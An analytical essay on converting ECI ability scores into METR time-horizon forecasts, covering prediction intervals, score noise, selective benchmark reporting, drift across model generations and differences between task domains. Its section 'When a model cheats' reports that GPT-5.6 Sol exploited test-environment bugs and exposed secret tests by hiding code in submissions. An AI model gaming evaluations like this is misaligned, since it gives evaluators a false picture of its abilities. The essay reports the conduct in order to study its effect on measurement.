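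In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argues that extrapolating METR's horizons with ECI scores greatly overestimates the length of research tasks that AI can do in practice. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predicted. This counts against using the 87-hour figure as evidence that Mythos could handle two-week research projects, but not against a forecast of METR's result, because METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work.

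*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new capability evaluations on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities still improved exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

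Longer tasks should make it easier to tell a 15-hour horizon from a 34-hour one. But the open forecasts were for TH1.1, and METR's previous change of suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. A similar increase would raise the 15.4 hours predicted for Opus 4.7 to 24, more than the 20 hours predicted for Opus 4.8. A fair comparison would require refitting the conversion to older models' horizons on the new suite, with their ability scores unchanged, before checking its predictions for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and the launch version of Mythos.

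## How uncertain a predicted horizon is

Errors in a conversion are easiest to follow on a logarithmic scale, where they add instead of multiplying. Write the fitted line as

$$\log_2 h = \bar y + b\,(C - \bar C)$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average ability score of the models used in the fit, $\bar y$ is the average of their log horizons, and $b$ is the slope in doublings per point. For a new model with score $C_0$, the error in the predicted log horizon has four parts:

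$$\delta\bar y \;+\; (C_0-\bar C)\,\delta b \;+\; b\,\delta C_0 \;+\; \varepsilon$$

The symbol $\delta$ marks the error in an estimate. An error in the line's average height, $\delta\bar y$, shifts every prediction equally. (The average height is more useful here than the usual intercept, which is the line's value at a score of zero, far from any real model.) An error in the slope matters more the further the new model's score is from the average. An error in the new model's score is multiplied by the slope, so at five points per doubling, a score one point too high lengthens the predicted horizon by 15%. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is scatter. Even with a perfect line and a perfect score, the new model's measured horizon would lie somewhat above or below the line, because models with the same ability can have different horizons and METR's measurements are noisy.

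### One case worked through

The standard formula for a prediction interval combines the scatter with the uncertainty in the height and slope:

$$\hat y_0 \;\pm\; t^{*}\, s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(C_0-\bar C)^2}{S}}$$

In this formula, $\hat y_0$ is the predicted log horizon, $n$ is the number of models in the fit, and $s$ is the typical distance of those models from the line. $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between their scores and the average score. The multiplier $t^{*}$ sets the confidence level. For 95% it is 2.20 with 13 models, and it falls towards 1.96 as the number of models grows. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of models around the line, $1/n$ for uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope.

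Thirteen models, from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6, have both a score in Epoch AI's table of September 1, 2026 and a corrected TH1.1 horizon in Donahue's table. Their average score is 146.7 and their average horizon (a geometric mean) is 2.04 hours. A straight line fitted to them has a slope of 4.55 points per doubling of the horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scores 161.1, which is 14.4 points or 3.17 doublings above the average, so its predicted 50% horizon is about 18 hours.

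The 13 models typically lie 0.47 doublings from the line, and $S$ is 597. The sum under the root is therefore $1 + 0.077 + 0.347$, and the 95% interval extends 1.23 doublings, or a factor of 2.35, in each direction. The prediction is 18 hours, so the interval runs from 8 to 43 hours.

Scatter causes about 70% of the variance here. Distance from the data has a modest effect so far, since even a model with an average score would have an interval extending a factor of 2.1 each way. At a score of 175, the factor would be about 3. But the formula applies only if the relationship stays a straight line, so it leaves out uncertainty about the curve's shape. Donahue's predictions for Mythos varied 3.5-fold depending on the shape used.

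### The average model and the next one

Charts of regressions often have a shaded band around the line, which shows the uncertainty in the average horizon of many models with a given score. The band usually comes from the same formula without the 1 under the root, or from refitting the line to resampled data, which gives much the same result. At Sol's score the band runs from 11.5 to 29 hours, much narrower than the range for Sol's own horizon. With enough data the band would shrink to almost nothing, but individual models would still scatter just as widely around the line.

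Donahue's chart for Mythos has a band of this kind, made by resampling. On Donahue's published data for the 14 newer models, the 95% range at Mythos's score is 13 to 20 hours for the line and 11 to 25 hours for a single model. Donahue also gives a range of 14.5 to 21.5 hours across 1,000 random splits of the data, but this too reflects only how much the line moves.

The line's 95% band is too narrow to use as a forecast for individual models. Of the 14 models used to fit the line, six lie outside the band: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All 14 lie inside the wider prediction interval.

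### Noise in the ability score

Epoch AI's earlier interval for Gemini 3 Pro spanned 1.4 doublings of predicted horizon, the factor of 2.6 mentioned above. In the September table, the interval is 151.3 to 155.1, a factor of 1.7. Interval widths vary widely among other models. GPT-5.1's interval is only 2.3 points wide, a factor of 1.4, while the interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 17 points wide, a factor of 11.

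GPT-5's score has no interval because Epoch fixes it at 150 to set the scale, but GPT-5's benchmark results are still noisy. If they overstate its ability, its score stays at 150 and the rescaling lowers other models' scores. A conversion that predicts a new model's horizon by adding doublings to GPT-5's horizon therefore needs the uncertainty in the gap between the two models' scores, which the new model's interval approximates.

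Sol's score has a 90% interval of 158.7 to 164.4. Adding all of this uncertainty to the prediction interval would count some of it twice, because errors in the scores of the 13 fitted models already contributed to their scatter. Epoch's intervals imply a typical error of about 1.4 points for those models and 1.7 for Sol. Adding only Sol's extra uncertainty widens its predicted range slightly, from 8–43 hours to 7–46 hours.

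Noise in the scores also flattens the fitted slope. The highest-scoring models tend to include some that got lucky on the benchmarks, and the lowest-scoring models some that were unlucky, but this luck doesn't affect their horizons. The noise therefore spreads the points out along the score axis only, and a line fitted through them rises less steeply than the true relationship. Noise in the horizons adds scatter but doesn't flatten the slope, as long as it is unrelated to the scores.

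The slope shrinks by the share of the variance in scores that is noise. That share is only about 4% for the 13 models, because their scores span 22 points, but roughly a fifth for the six models from GPT-5 onwards, whose scores span about six points. A forecaster who fits only the newest models to avoid outdated ones therefore gets a flatter line.

Whether to correct the slope depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The flattened line is right for another model from the same group, since a high score in that group probably involved some luck. But we already expected a new frontier model to score higher than its predecessors, so a high score is weaker evidence of luck, and the flattened line makes its predicted horizon too short. Correcting the 4% would raise the prediction for Sol from 18 hours to 20.

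Epoch AI accounts for score noise more fully when it projects the index. It refits the trend to 500 resampled sets of scores, adds the scatter around each line, and pools the results into one distribution. The middle 90% is its prediction interval for the next record-setting model. For January 1, 2027, that interval runs from 166.2 to 176.4. Converting those scores into horizons gives about a fourfold range, or two doublings, before adding any error from the conversion.

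A conversion could use the same procedure, with ability in place of the date and the log horizon in place of ability. However, resampling would add more noise to the ability scores, and because a conversion uses those scores as the predictor, the noise would flatten the slope further. Epoch's trend doesn't have this problem because the score is its outcome.

### Results that developers leave out

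Intervals calculated from published results can't account for unpublished ones. Suppose six equally weighted benchmarks would individually give a model scores of 146, 148, 150, 152, 154 and 156. Its overall score should be 151. If the developer publishes only the best four results, the overall score becomes 153. If the predicted horizon doubles every five points, it is then 32% too long.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose results in this way. It includes scores from its own evaluations and from independent leaderboards, regardless of how well the model did. It also requires results from at least four benchmarks to score a model. These safeguards reduce the problem most for models that outsiders have tested widely. A newly released model may have few results other than its developer's, and the model in the example above would meet the four-benchmark minimum.

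Developers' figures can also be too high on the benchmarks they do publish. Donahue cites earlier research that compared 180 pairs of self-reported and independent scores and found the self-reported ones 1.13 percentage points higher on average. The effect of this gap depends on where the model is on the benchmark's curve. On a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, it corresponds to about 0.6 ECI points when the model scores 50% and 1.5 when it scores 90%. If all of a model's results were inflated by this much, its predicted horizon would be 8% too long in the first case and 23% in the second.

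Inflation that affects all models equally doesn't harm a conversion, because the fit absorbs it. Errors arise when a new model's results are more inflated, or more carefully selected, than those of the models in the fit. The 180 pairs don't measure selection, because a benchmark that a developer left out can't form a pair.

### What METR's intervals include

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 719 minutes, with a 95% interval from 319 to 3,950. The lower end is 1.2 doublings below the estimate, and the upper end is 2.5 doublings above it. GPT-5's interval is far more symmetric, from 114 to 407 minutes around an estimate of 203.

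To get these intervals, METR repeatedly draws families of related tasks at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite, which METR regards as the largest source of uncertainty. A few tasks can change a model's horizon substantially. Without the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6 had done much better than Opus 4.5 on four public machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 never solved and Opus 4.6 solved on every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

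The intervals leave out errors in the human times. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, according to its announcement of TH1.1. By METR's analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, which probably makes the longest 50% horizons too long. METR tried to gauge the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths and extrapolating back to zero noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7.6 hours, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. A conversion fitted to METR's published horizons reproduces any such bias, so it could predict METR's next result accurately and still overstate the length of tasks the model can do.

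Errors in METR's horizons also tend to affect many models in the same direction, because all the models attempt the same tasks. Independent errors of the size METR's intervals imply would by themselves typically put a model a factor of 1.3 from any line, but Donahue's 14 newer models are typically within a factor of 1.2. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, but that it still makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The shared error doesn't show up as scatter, so a prediction interval based on scatter covers only what METR would measure with the current task suite. A different but equally reasonable suite could move all the horizons together.

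### Above 16 hours

Only five of the tasks in TH1.1 take people 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reported in May 2026. If a model goes from always failing one of them to always completing it, its average success rate on the five rises by 20 percentage points. For a model with a horizon of 20 or 30 hours, METR has to infer where success drops to 50% mainly from shorter tasks, most of which the model completes. A small change in the slope of the fitted curve can therefore move the estimated horizon by many hours. METR calls measurements in this range unstable, although it thinks it could still use the suite to distinguish a much more capable model from the current leaders. In a February progress report, METR (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

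Mythos's horizon is known only to be "at least 16 hours," which limits how a conversion can use it. Entering it as exactly 16 would pull the fitted line down at the top, and leaving it out would discard the evidence about the most able model. A censored regression avoids both problems by requiring only that Mythos's horizon be 16 hours or more. The 16-hour limit applies to TH1.1. Newsroom America reports that METR added longer tasks in November 2026, which should raise the limit.

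The March 2026 correction had a related cause. METR's software had been penalising steep success curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, almost all the tasks are shorter than the horizon, and a shallower curve can match their high success rates on those tasks only if it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

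Such a correction changes the slope of a conversion as well as lowering it. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at about 60 minutes. The two models are 13.2 ECI points apart, so each doubling of the horizon takes 3.4 points with the old horizons and 3.7 with the corrected ones. A forecaster who still uses a line fitted before March will therefore overestimate new models' horizons, and the error will grow with their ECI scores.

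### When a model cheats

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule matters more than all the statistical errors in this section. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol, for example, exposed a task's secret tests by hiding code in intermediate submissions. METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold.

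| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At five points per doubling, that is about 23 ECI points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such run as a failure can make the horizon too short. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data on several informative long tasks, which made the interval very wide. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

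The conversion's range of 7 to 46 hours for Sol includes the 11.3 hours but not the other two figures. This is some evidence against a sudden leap in ability, and METR reached a similar view from Sol's other benchmark results and the long-term trend. But this result can't show that counting cheating as failure is the right rule, because METR used that rule for the models that determined the line.

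### Stating a prediction honestly

GPT-5.6 Sol's predicted 50% horizon, as METR would measure it on TH1.1 with cheating counted as failure, is about 18 hours, with a 95% prediction interval of 7 to 46 hours. An honest report of this prediction would also include the edition of the ability scores, the 13 models in the fit, and the fact that the horizons include the March correction. It would note that Sol is about five points above the most able of those models, and that the interval assumes a straight line and an unchanged task suite. Readers should also know if most of Sol's benchmark results came from OpenAI. Predicting the 80% horizon would require a separate regression and interval.

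The forecaster should also give a probability that the horizon exceeds 16 hours, which is about 60% for Sol. METR may publish only a lower bound for a model in that range, which can be used to score this probability but not a central estimate.

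## Whether the conversion holds across model generations

A fixed log-linear conversion makes a claim about the past that anyone can check. Let $k$ be the number of ECI points per doubling of the horizon. If ability scores rise by $r$ points a year, horizons should double $g$ times a year, where

$$g = \frac{r}{k}$$

If $k$ is constant, it should be the same whichever model generations we compare. If scores start rising 90% faster, horizons should start doubling 90% faster on the same date. Drift is a change in $k$ over time.

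Drift is easy to confuse with a bend in the line because newer frontier models nearly always have higher scores. If the line bends, points per doubling depend on a model's score, regardless of its release date. A forecaster can replace a bent line with a curve, but has to refit a drifting line for every generation.

### Four pairs of models

The simplest check is to divide the gain in score between two models by the number of times the horizon doubled. The table uses Epoch AI's scores of September 1, 2026 and the corrected TH1.1 horizons that Donahue lists. From o1 to GPT-5, for example, the score rose by 7.33 points and the horizon grew from 38.8 to 203 minutes, a factor of 5.23. That is $\log_2 5.23 = 2.39$ doublings, or $7.33 / 2.39 = 3.07$ points per doubling.

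| Pair | Points gained | Horizon (minutes) | Doublings | Points per doubling | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 16.48 | 4.0 to 38.8 | 3.28 | 5.0 | 3.6–8.3 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 7.33 | 38.8 to 203 | 2.39 | 3.1 | 2.0–6.3 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.98 | 203 to 719 | 1.82 | 2.7 | 1.3 or more |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.22 | 203 to 350 | 0.78 | 7.9 | 2.8 or more |

Taken at face value, the conversion changed a lot. Each doubling of the time horizon took 5.0 points at first and then 3.1. After GPT-5, it took either 2.7 or 7.9 points, depending on which of two models released on the same day we choose.

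Measurement error could explain all of these differences, since 4.3 lies inside all four ranges in the last column. The ranges come from METR's 95% intervals, and the last two have no upper limit because those intervals allow for no growth in the horizon. Treating the two models' errors as independent makes the ranges somewhat too wide, because all the models attempt the same tasks, but the ranges also ignore errors in the ability scores. The 90% interval for GPT-4's ability score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which by itself would move the first figure anywhere from 3.8 to 6.7.

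The apparent fall from 5.0 to 3.1 points per doubling also depends heavily on o1, which appears in both pairs. An unusually short horizon for o1 raises the first figure and lowers the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about two months after o1 and scores about one point lower, but has a horizon of 60 minutes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the middle model, the figures are 4.0 and 4.7, so points per doubling rise instead of falling.

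### All the matched models together

Averaging over groups of models reduces the influence of any single model. Eighteen of Donahue's 19 models have a score in Epoch AI's table. The other is listed as GPT-5.1, but its release date matches that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which isn't in that table.

| Release dates | Models | Average ECI | Average horizon (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 5 | 127.5 | 5.5 minutes |
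| September 2024 to August 5, 2025 | 7 | 141.3 | 53 minutes |
| August 7, 2025 (GPT-5) to February 2026 | 6 | 152.9 | 5.4 hours |

The conversion shows little sign of having changed over three years, during which horizons grew more than a hundredfold. From the first group of models to the second, the average score rose by 13.8 points and the horizon doubled 3.26 times, or 4.2 points per doubling. From the second group to the third, the score rose by 11.6 points and the horizon doubled 2.62 times, or 4.4 points per doubling. A straight line fitted to all 18 models has a slope of 4.3 points per doubling, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 4.8, and each group's average horizon is within about 3% of that line.

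The test is much weaker for the most recent models. A line fitted to only the six newest models has a slope of 6.4 points per doubling, but their scores span only about six points, so the data are also consistent with no relationship. The horizon estimates for the newest models are also the least precise. The test could easily have missed a change that began after GPT-5.

Another way to look for drift is to check whether newer models have longer horizons than older models with the same score. They seem to, but the difference may be due to developer rather than release date. Adding release date to the line through the 18 models gives an effect of about 0.8 doublings of the horizon a year, with an interval that barely excludes zero. Claude models, however, tend to have longer horizons than their scores predict, and relatively few of the earliest models in the sample are Claude models. If the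 fit gives Claude models their own parallel line, the effect of release date falls to 0.1 doublings a year, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.0.

There is some evidence that scores rose less per doubling of the time horizon among the oldest models. From GPT-4 to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, horizons grew from 4 to 11 minutes while scores rose only 3.8 points, or 2.5 points per doubling. This fits the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. However, the full step from the first group to the second covers most of that stretch, and scores rose by a typical 4.2 points per doubling over that step.

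### Did both measures speed up together?

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best ability score over time. The slope rises in April 2024 from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

A fixed conversion can't produce both results. If scores sped up by 90% while horizons kept their old pace for six months, points per doubling would have risen by 90% in April. When horizons sped up by 40% in October, points per doubling would have fallen to about 36% above their original value. The table of pairs instead shows a fall from 5.0 to 3.1, which makes either change hard to believe.

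The estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up in scores runs from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3.1, which includes the 40% speed-up found for horizons. Its interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. This ends before the October date found for horizons, but that date is also an estimate. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an analyst repeatedly removed a random fifth of METR's record-setting models and refitted the two lines. The median date of the change was late April 2024, the same month Epoch AI found for scores, and 5% of the fits put it at the start of 2023 or earlier. A reader who had used such regressions for years had warned that the point where the lines meet isn't robust. Two analyses of much the same METR data therefore give dates about six months apart, which is as large as the gap that drift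 would have to explain.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) puts more of the speed-up in 2025. He estimates that horizons doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. If scores rose by 15 points a year in both 2024 and 2025, each doubling corresponded to 7.6 points in 2024 and 5.5 in 2025. These horizons come from METR's original task suite, on which they grew more slowly than on TH1.1.

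The dates matter less if both accelerations have the same cause. Epoch AI's later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, found that separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit both measures best. In Epoch AI's September 2026 trends, ability scores rise by 6.4 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14.2 for reasoning models. Among the record-setting models in Donahue's table, horizons double about every nine months for non-reasoning models and every 3.7 months for reasoning models. Each doubling therefore corresponds to 4.9 points for non-reasoning models and 4.4 for reasoning models. Scores rise 2.2 times as fast for reasoning models, and horizons double 2.5 times as fast, which is close to the match a fixed conversion predicts. The non-reasoning horizon trend rests on only four models, so the agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence.

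It is less clear which feature of reasoning models made the difference. Within a few months, developers began using more computing power when models answer questions, more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and explicit step-by-step reasoning. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that the faster horizon trend seemed to begin before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, and to include several models that didn't reason at length. One reader suggested that reinforcement learning had come first, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already unusually good at software engineering.

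A common cause would explain why the conversion has worked, but the conversion would keep working only while that cause raises ability scores and time horizons in the same proportion. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. If more of the benchmarks in the ECI had resembled WeirdML, the ECI would have sped up less in 2024 while horizons sped up just as much, so each doubling of the time horizon would have corresponded to fewer ECI points.

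A more recent acceleration also tests the conversion. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Public time horizons are roughly consistent with this. They doubled every 3.7 months from Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) to Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025), then every 2.1 months up to Opus 4.6, which is 1.7 times as fast.

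That comparison depends on Opus 4.6, whose horizon is very uncertain. METR's estimate for the index also includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Without horizons for the unreleased models, outsiders can't check whether the conversion still held when growth sped up.

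### What could cause real drift

Training aimed at long agentic tasks could lengthen horizons more than it raises a general ability score. Suppose an index gives equal weight to long software tasks and everything else, and the horizon doubles with every four points gained on the software tasks. One generation gains eight points on each half, so the index rises by eight and the horizon doubles twice, at four index points per doubling. The next generation, trained mainly on long software tasks, gains 12 points on those and four on everything else. The index again rises by eight, but the horizon doubles three times, at about 2.7 index points per doubling.

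Donahue suspects something like this in Opus 4.6, which has twice the horizon of GPT-5.2 despite a similar score. The effect may not last, because a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thinks that growth in the 80% horizon sped up while developers were scaling up reinforcement learning and returned to its earlier pace after o3. The commenter attributes the slowdown to such training now using so much computing power that developers can't easily increase it another tenfold or hundredfold. If so, a conversion fitted during the scale-up would predict horizons that are too long for later models.

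Changes in the mix of benchmarks could make the conversion drift even if training stayed the same. In the example, if the index gave three-quarters of its weight to long tasks, the second generation would gain ten points instead of eight, so each of the same three doublings would take 3.3 points. As old benchmarks become too easy, the newest scores depend increasingly on a few hard tests. Donahue quotes Anthropic acknowledging that few benchmarks were hard enough to pin down Claude Mythos Preview's score. The conversion could therefore depend on whether the next hard tests involve mathematics or software.

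Re-estimated scores can make the conversion appear to drift. Between Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025 and its September 2026 table, GPT-5.2's score rose from 152.0 to 153.3, while GPT-5 stayed at 150 by definition. On the same METR horizons, this changes the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 from 2.6 points per doubling to 4.2. The effect is small for models further apart. The gap between GPT-4 and o1 is 16.48 points in both editions, and the gap between o1 and GPT-5 shrank only from 7.7 to 7.3. A forecaster who combines scores from different editions could mistake these revisions for a change in the models.

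### An illustration with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how much the choice of slope matters beyond the measured range. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon is 203 minutes, or 3.38 hours. At the familiar five points per doubling, Astra's 50% horizon would be

$$3.38 \times 2^{17/5} \approx 36\ \text{hours}$$

and at the 3.07 points per doubling between o1 and GPT-5 it would be

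$$3.38 \times 2^{17/3.07} \approx 157\ \text{hours}$$

Thirty-six hours is about one working week, and 157 hours is nearly a working month. These figures illustrate the slope's effect and are not forecasts. The line through all 18 models gives 52 hours, with a 95% prediction interval from 25 to 107 hours if the line stays straight. That interval includes 36 hours but not 157, so the steeper conversion would require a change not seen in the existing data.

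### Measurements that could separate the two

TH1.1 can't distinguish 36 hours from 157, because both are above its 16-hour limit. It might still test the two slopes at 80% success. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 38 minutes. If 80% horizons double at the same rate as 50% horizons, Astra's would be about 6.7 hours at five points per doubling and 30 hours at 3.07 points. A measured horizon near seven hours would support five points per doubling, while one above 16 hours would count strongly against it.

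Early evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol is inconclusive. Sol scores 11 points above GPT-5, so five points per doubling predicts a 50% horizon of 16 hours, while the steeper conversion predicts 41 hours. The standard figure from METR (2026), 11.3 hours, is closer to the first prediction, but leaving out the cheating runs gives 71 hours, which is closer to the second.

To separate drift from a bend, METR would need to measure new models that score about the same as older ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, came out in March 2026 but scores 146.3, slightly below o3. The line through the 18 models predicts that its horizon is just under two hours. If newer models gained 0.8 doublings a year at the same score, its horizon would be nearly three hours. METR's error on a single model is larger than that difference, so the test would need perhaps half a dozen such models, preferably from developers whose older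 models METR has also measured.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b eight months after o1. Its ability score is two points lower than o1's, but its time horizon on METR's original suite was slightly longer, at 42 minutes compared with 39. A fixed conversion would have predicted about 29 minutes for gpt-oss-120b. METR's interval for the model runs from 19 to 82 minutes, which includes that prediction, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the conversion has drifted.

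METR could eventually use the longer tasks it added in November 2026 to directly measure horizons like those in the Astra illustration. To compare generations, it would also have to run older models on the new suite, which becomes harder with time. When METR introduced TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with earlier horizons, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others and some needed major scaffold changes.

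## Whether the conversion holds across task domains and developers

METR's task suite, TH1.1, is narrower than the set of benchmarks behind an ability score such as the ECI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), TH1.1 has 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, five in research engineering, and 66 software actions that take a person under a minute. The ECI also includes mathematics, science questions and tests that use images.

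Two models can therefore have the same ability score but different time horizons. Suppose an index is the average of a software score and a mathematics score. One model scores 155 on software and 145 on mathematics, and the other scores the reverse, so both have an index of 150. If the horizon depends only on the software score and doubles every 4.3 points, the first model's horizon is about five times as long as the second's.

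A conversion for another domain needs its own constants:

$$\log_2 h_d = \frac{C - D_d}{k_d}$$

Here $h_d$ is the horizon in hours on tasks from domain $d$, $D_d$ is the ability score at which that horizon is one hour, and $k_d$ is the number of score points per doubling of the horizon. METR's usual measurements give these constants only for software.

### METR's comparison of domains

The main evidence on other domains is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR mostly reused public results from nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long their tasks take people. It added a term for lucky guesses to its usual curve:

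$$p = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

The chance of guessing correctly, $c$, is 0.25 on a question with four options. The slope $\beta$ is measured here per doubling of task length, so a slope of 0.6 means that each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8.

Where results were available for single tasks or for groups of easy and hard tasks, METR estimated both the horizon $h$ and the slope $\beta$. Many benchmarks are published with only one overall percentage per model, which isn't enough to estimate both, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and solved for the horizon that would produce the model's overall score.

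The assumed slope has little effect on the horizon for a middling score but a large effect for a high one. On a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of 4-minute, 16-minute and 64-minute tasks and no guessing, a model that scores 60% has a horizon of 28 minutes if the slope is 0.6 and 25 minutes if it is 1.2. A model that scores 90% has a horizon of 5.1 hours with the first slope and 1.9 hours with the second, both longer than any task in the benchmark.

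When METR tried the shortcut on its own suite, the results were within a factor of two of the original horizons and usually within 25%. The shortcut was less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6, and overestimated both the best models' horizons and the growth rate.

The table gives METR's results for 2025. The last column assumes that ability scores rise by 15 ECI points a year.

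| Domain | Benchmarks or data | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and coding | GPQA, MATH, mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's suite | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months | 2.5–7.5 |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | similar | similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driving software | – | about 20 months | 25 |

METR's software suite was not an outlier in the first group. Horizons for computer use, meaning work done through a desktop or web browser, grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind. They were 40 to 100 times shorter, which is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At 4.3 ECI points per doubling, a model would need another 23 to 29 points for its computer-use horizon to match its current software horizon. A conversion fitted to software horizons would predict computer-use horizons that are far too long, even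 if it had the right slope. The self-driving figure is only a comparison of rates of progress, since the ECI doesn't score driving software.

The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough, and METR warns against relying on any one of them. For the mock AIME, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For OSWorld, it used the lengths of human demonstrations and adjusted them because people succeeded only 72% of the time. The benchmarks also omit most of what people do in large, well-paid occupations such as nursing and management.

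### When task length barely matters

METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half the models had slopes below 0.25. Below that slope, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%, which METR considered too weak a relationship for a time horizon to be very meaningful.

Video questions were the clearest case, because a video's length is a poor measure of human working time. Someone who can skip through a video may need only a few minutes to answer a question about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of the questions about videos under two minutes and 67% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes of video.

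METR also checked whether irrelevant footage was obscuring a relationship between video length and success rate. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no effect. METR suspects that these questions require about the same number of steps however long the video is.

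Similar problems arise with paid work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not significantly related to the job's price. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, found that success falls less steeply with task length than Kwa and colleagues found on software. Its analysis suggests errors in the recorded task lengths are unlikely to explain the difference.

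When the slope is shallow, small errors in the ability score cause large errors in the predicted horizon. If one ECI point raises the log-odds of success by $\alpha$, and each doubling of task length lowers them by $\beta$ (the slope), then the horizon doubles every $k = \beta/\alpha$ points. For software, with 4.3 points per doubling and a slope of 0.6, $\alpha$ is about 0.14. In a domain with the same $\alpha$ but a slope of 0.2, the horizon would double every 1.4 points. An error of 1.5 points in the ability score would then change the predicted horizon by a factor of two, compared with 1.3 for software. Small improvements in the model would also produce large increases in its horizon.

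An ability score can still be useful in domains where human time doesn't predict AI results. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a single scale of difficulty can describe those results well. The score could then predict success rates, but there would be no sound way to convert it into hours.

### Cybersecurity, machine learning and computer use in 2026

Results in cybersecurity match METR's most closely. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, reports 80% horizons on short, self-contained hacking tasks, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons over a similar period.

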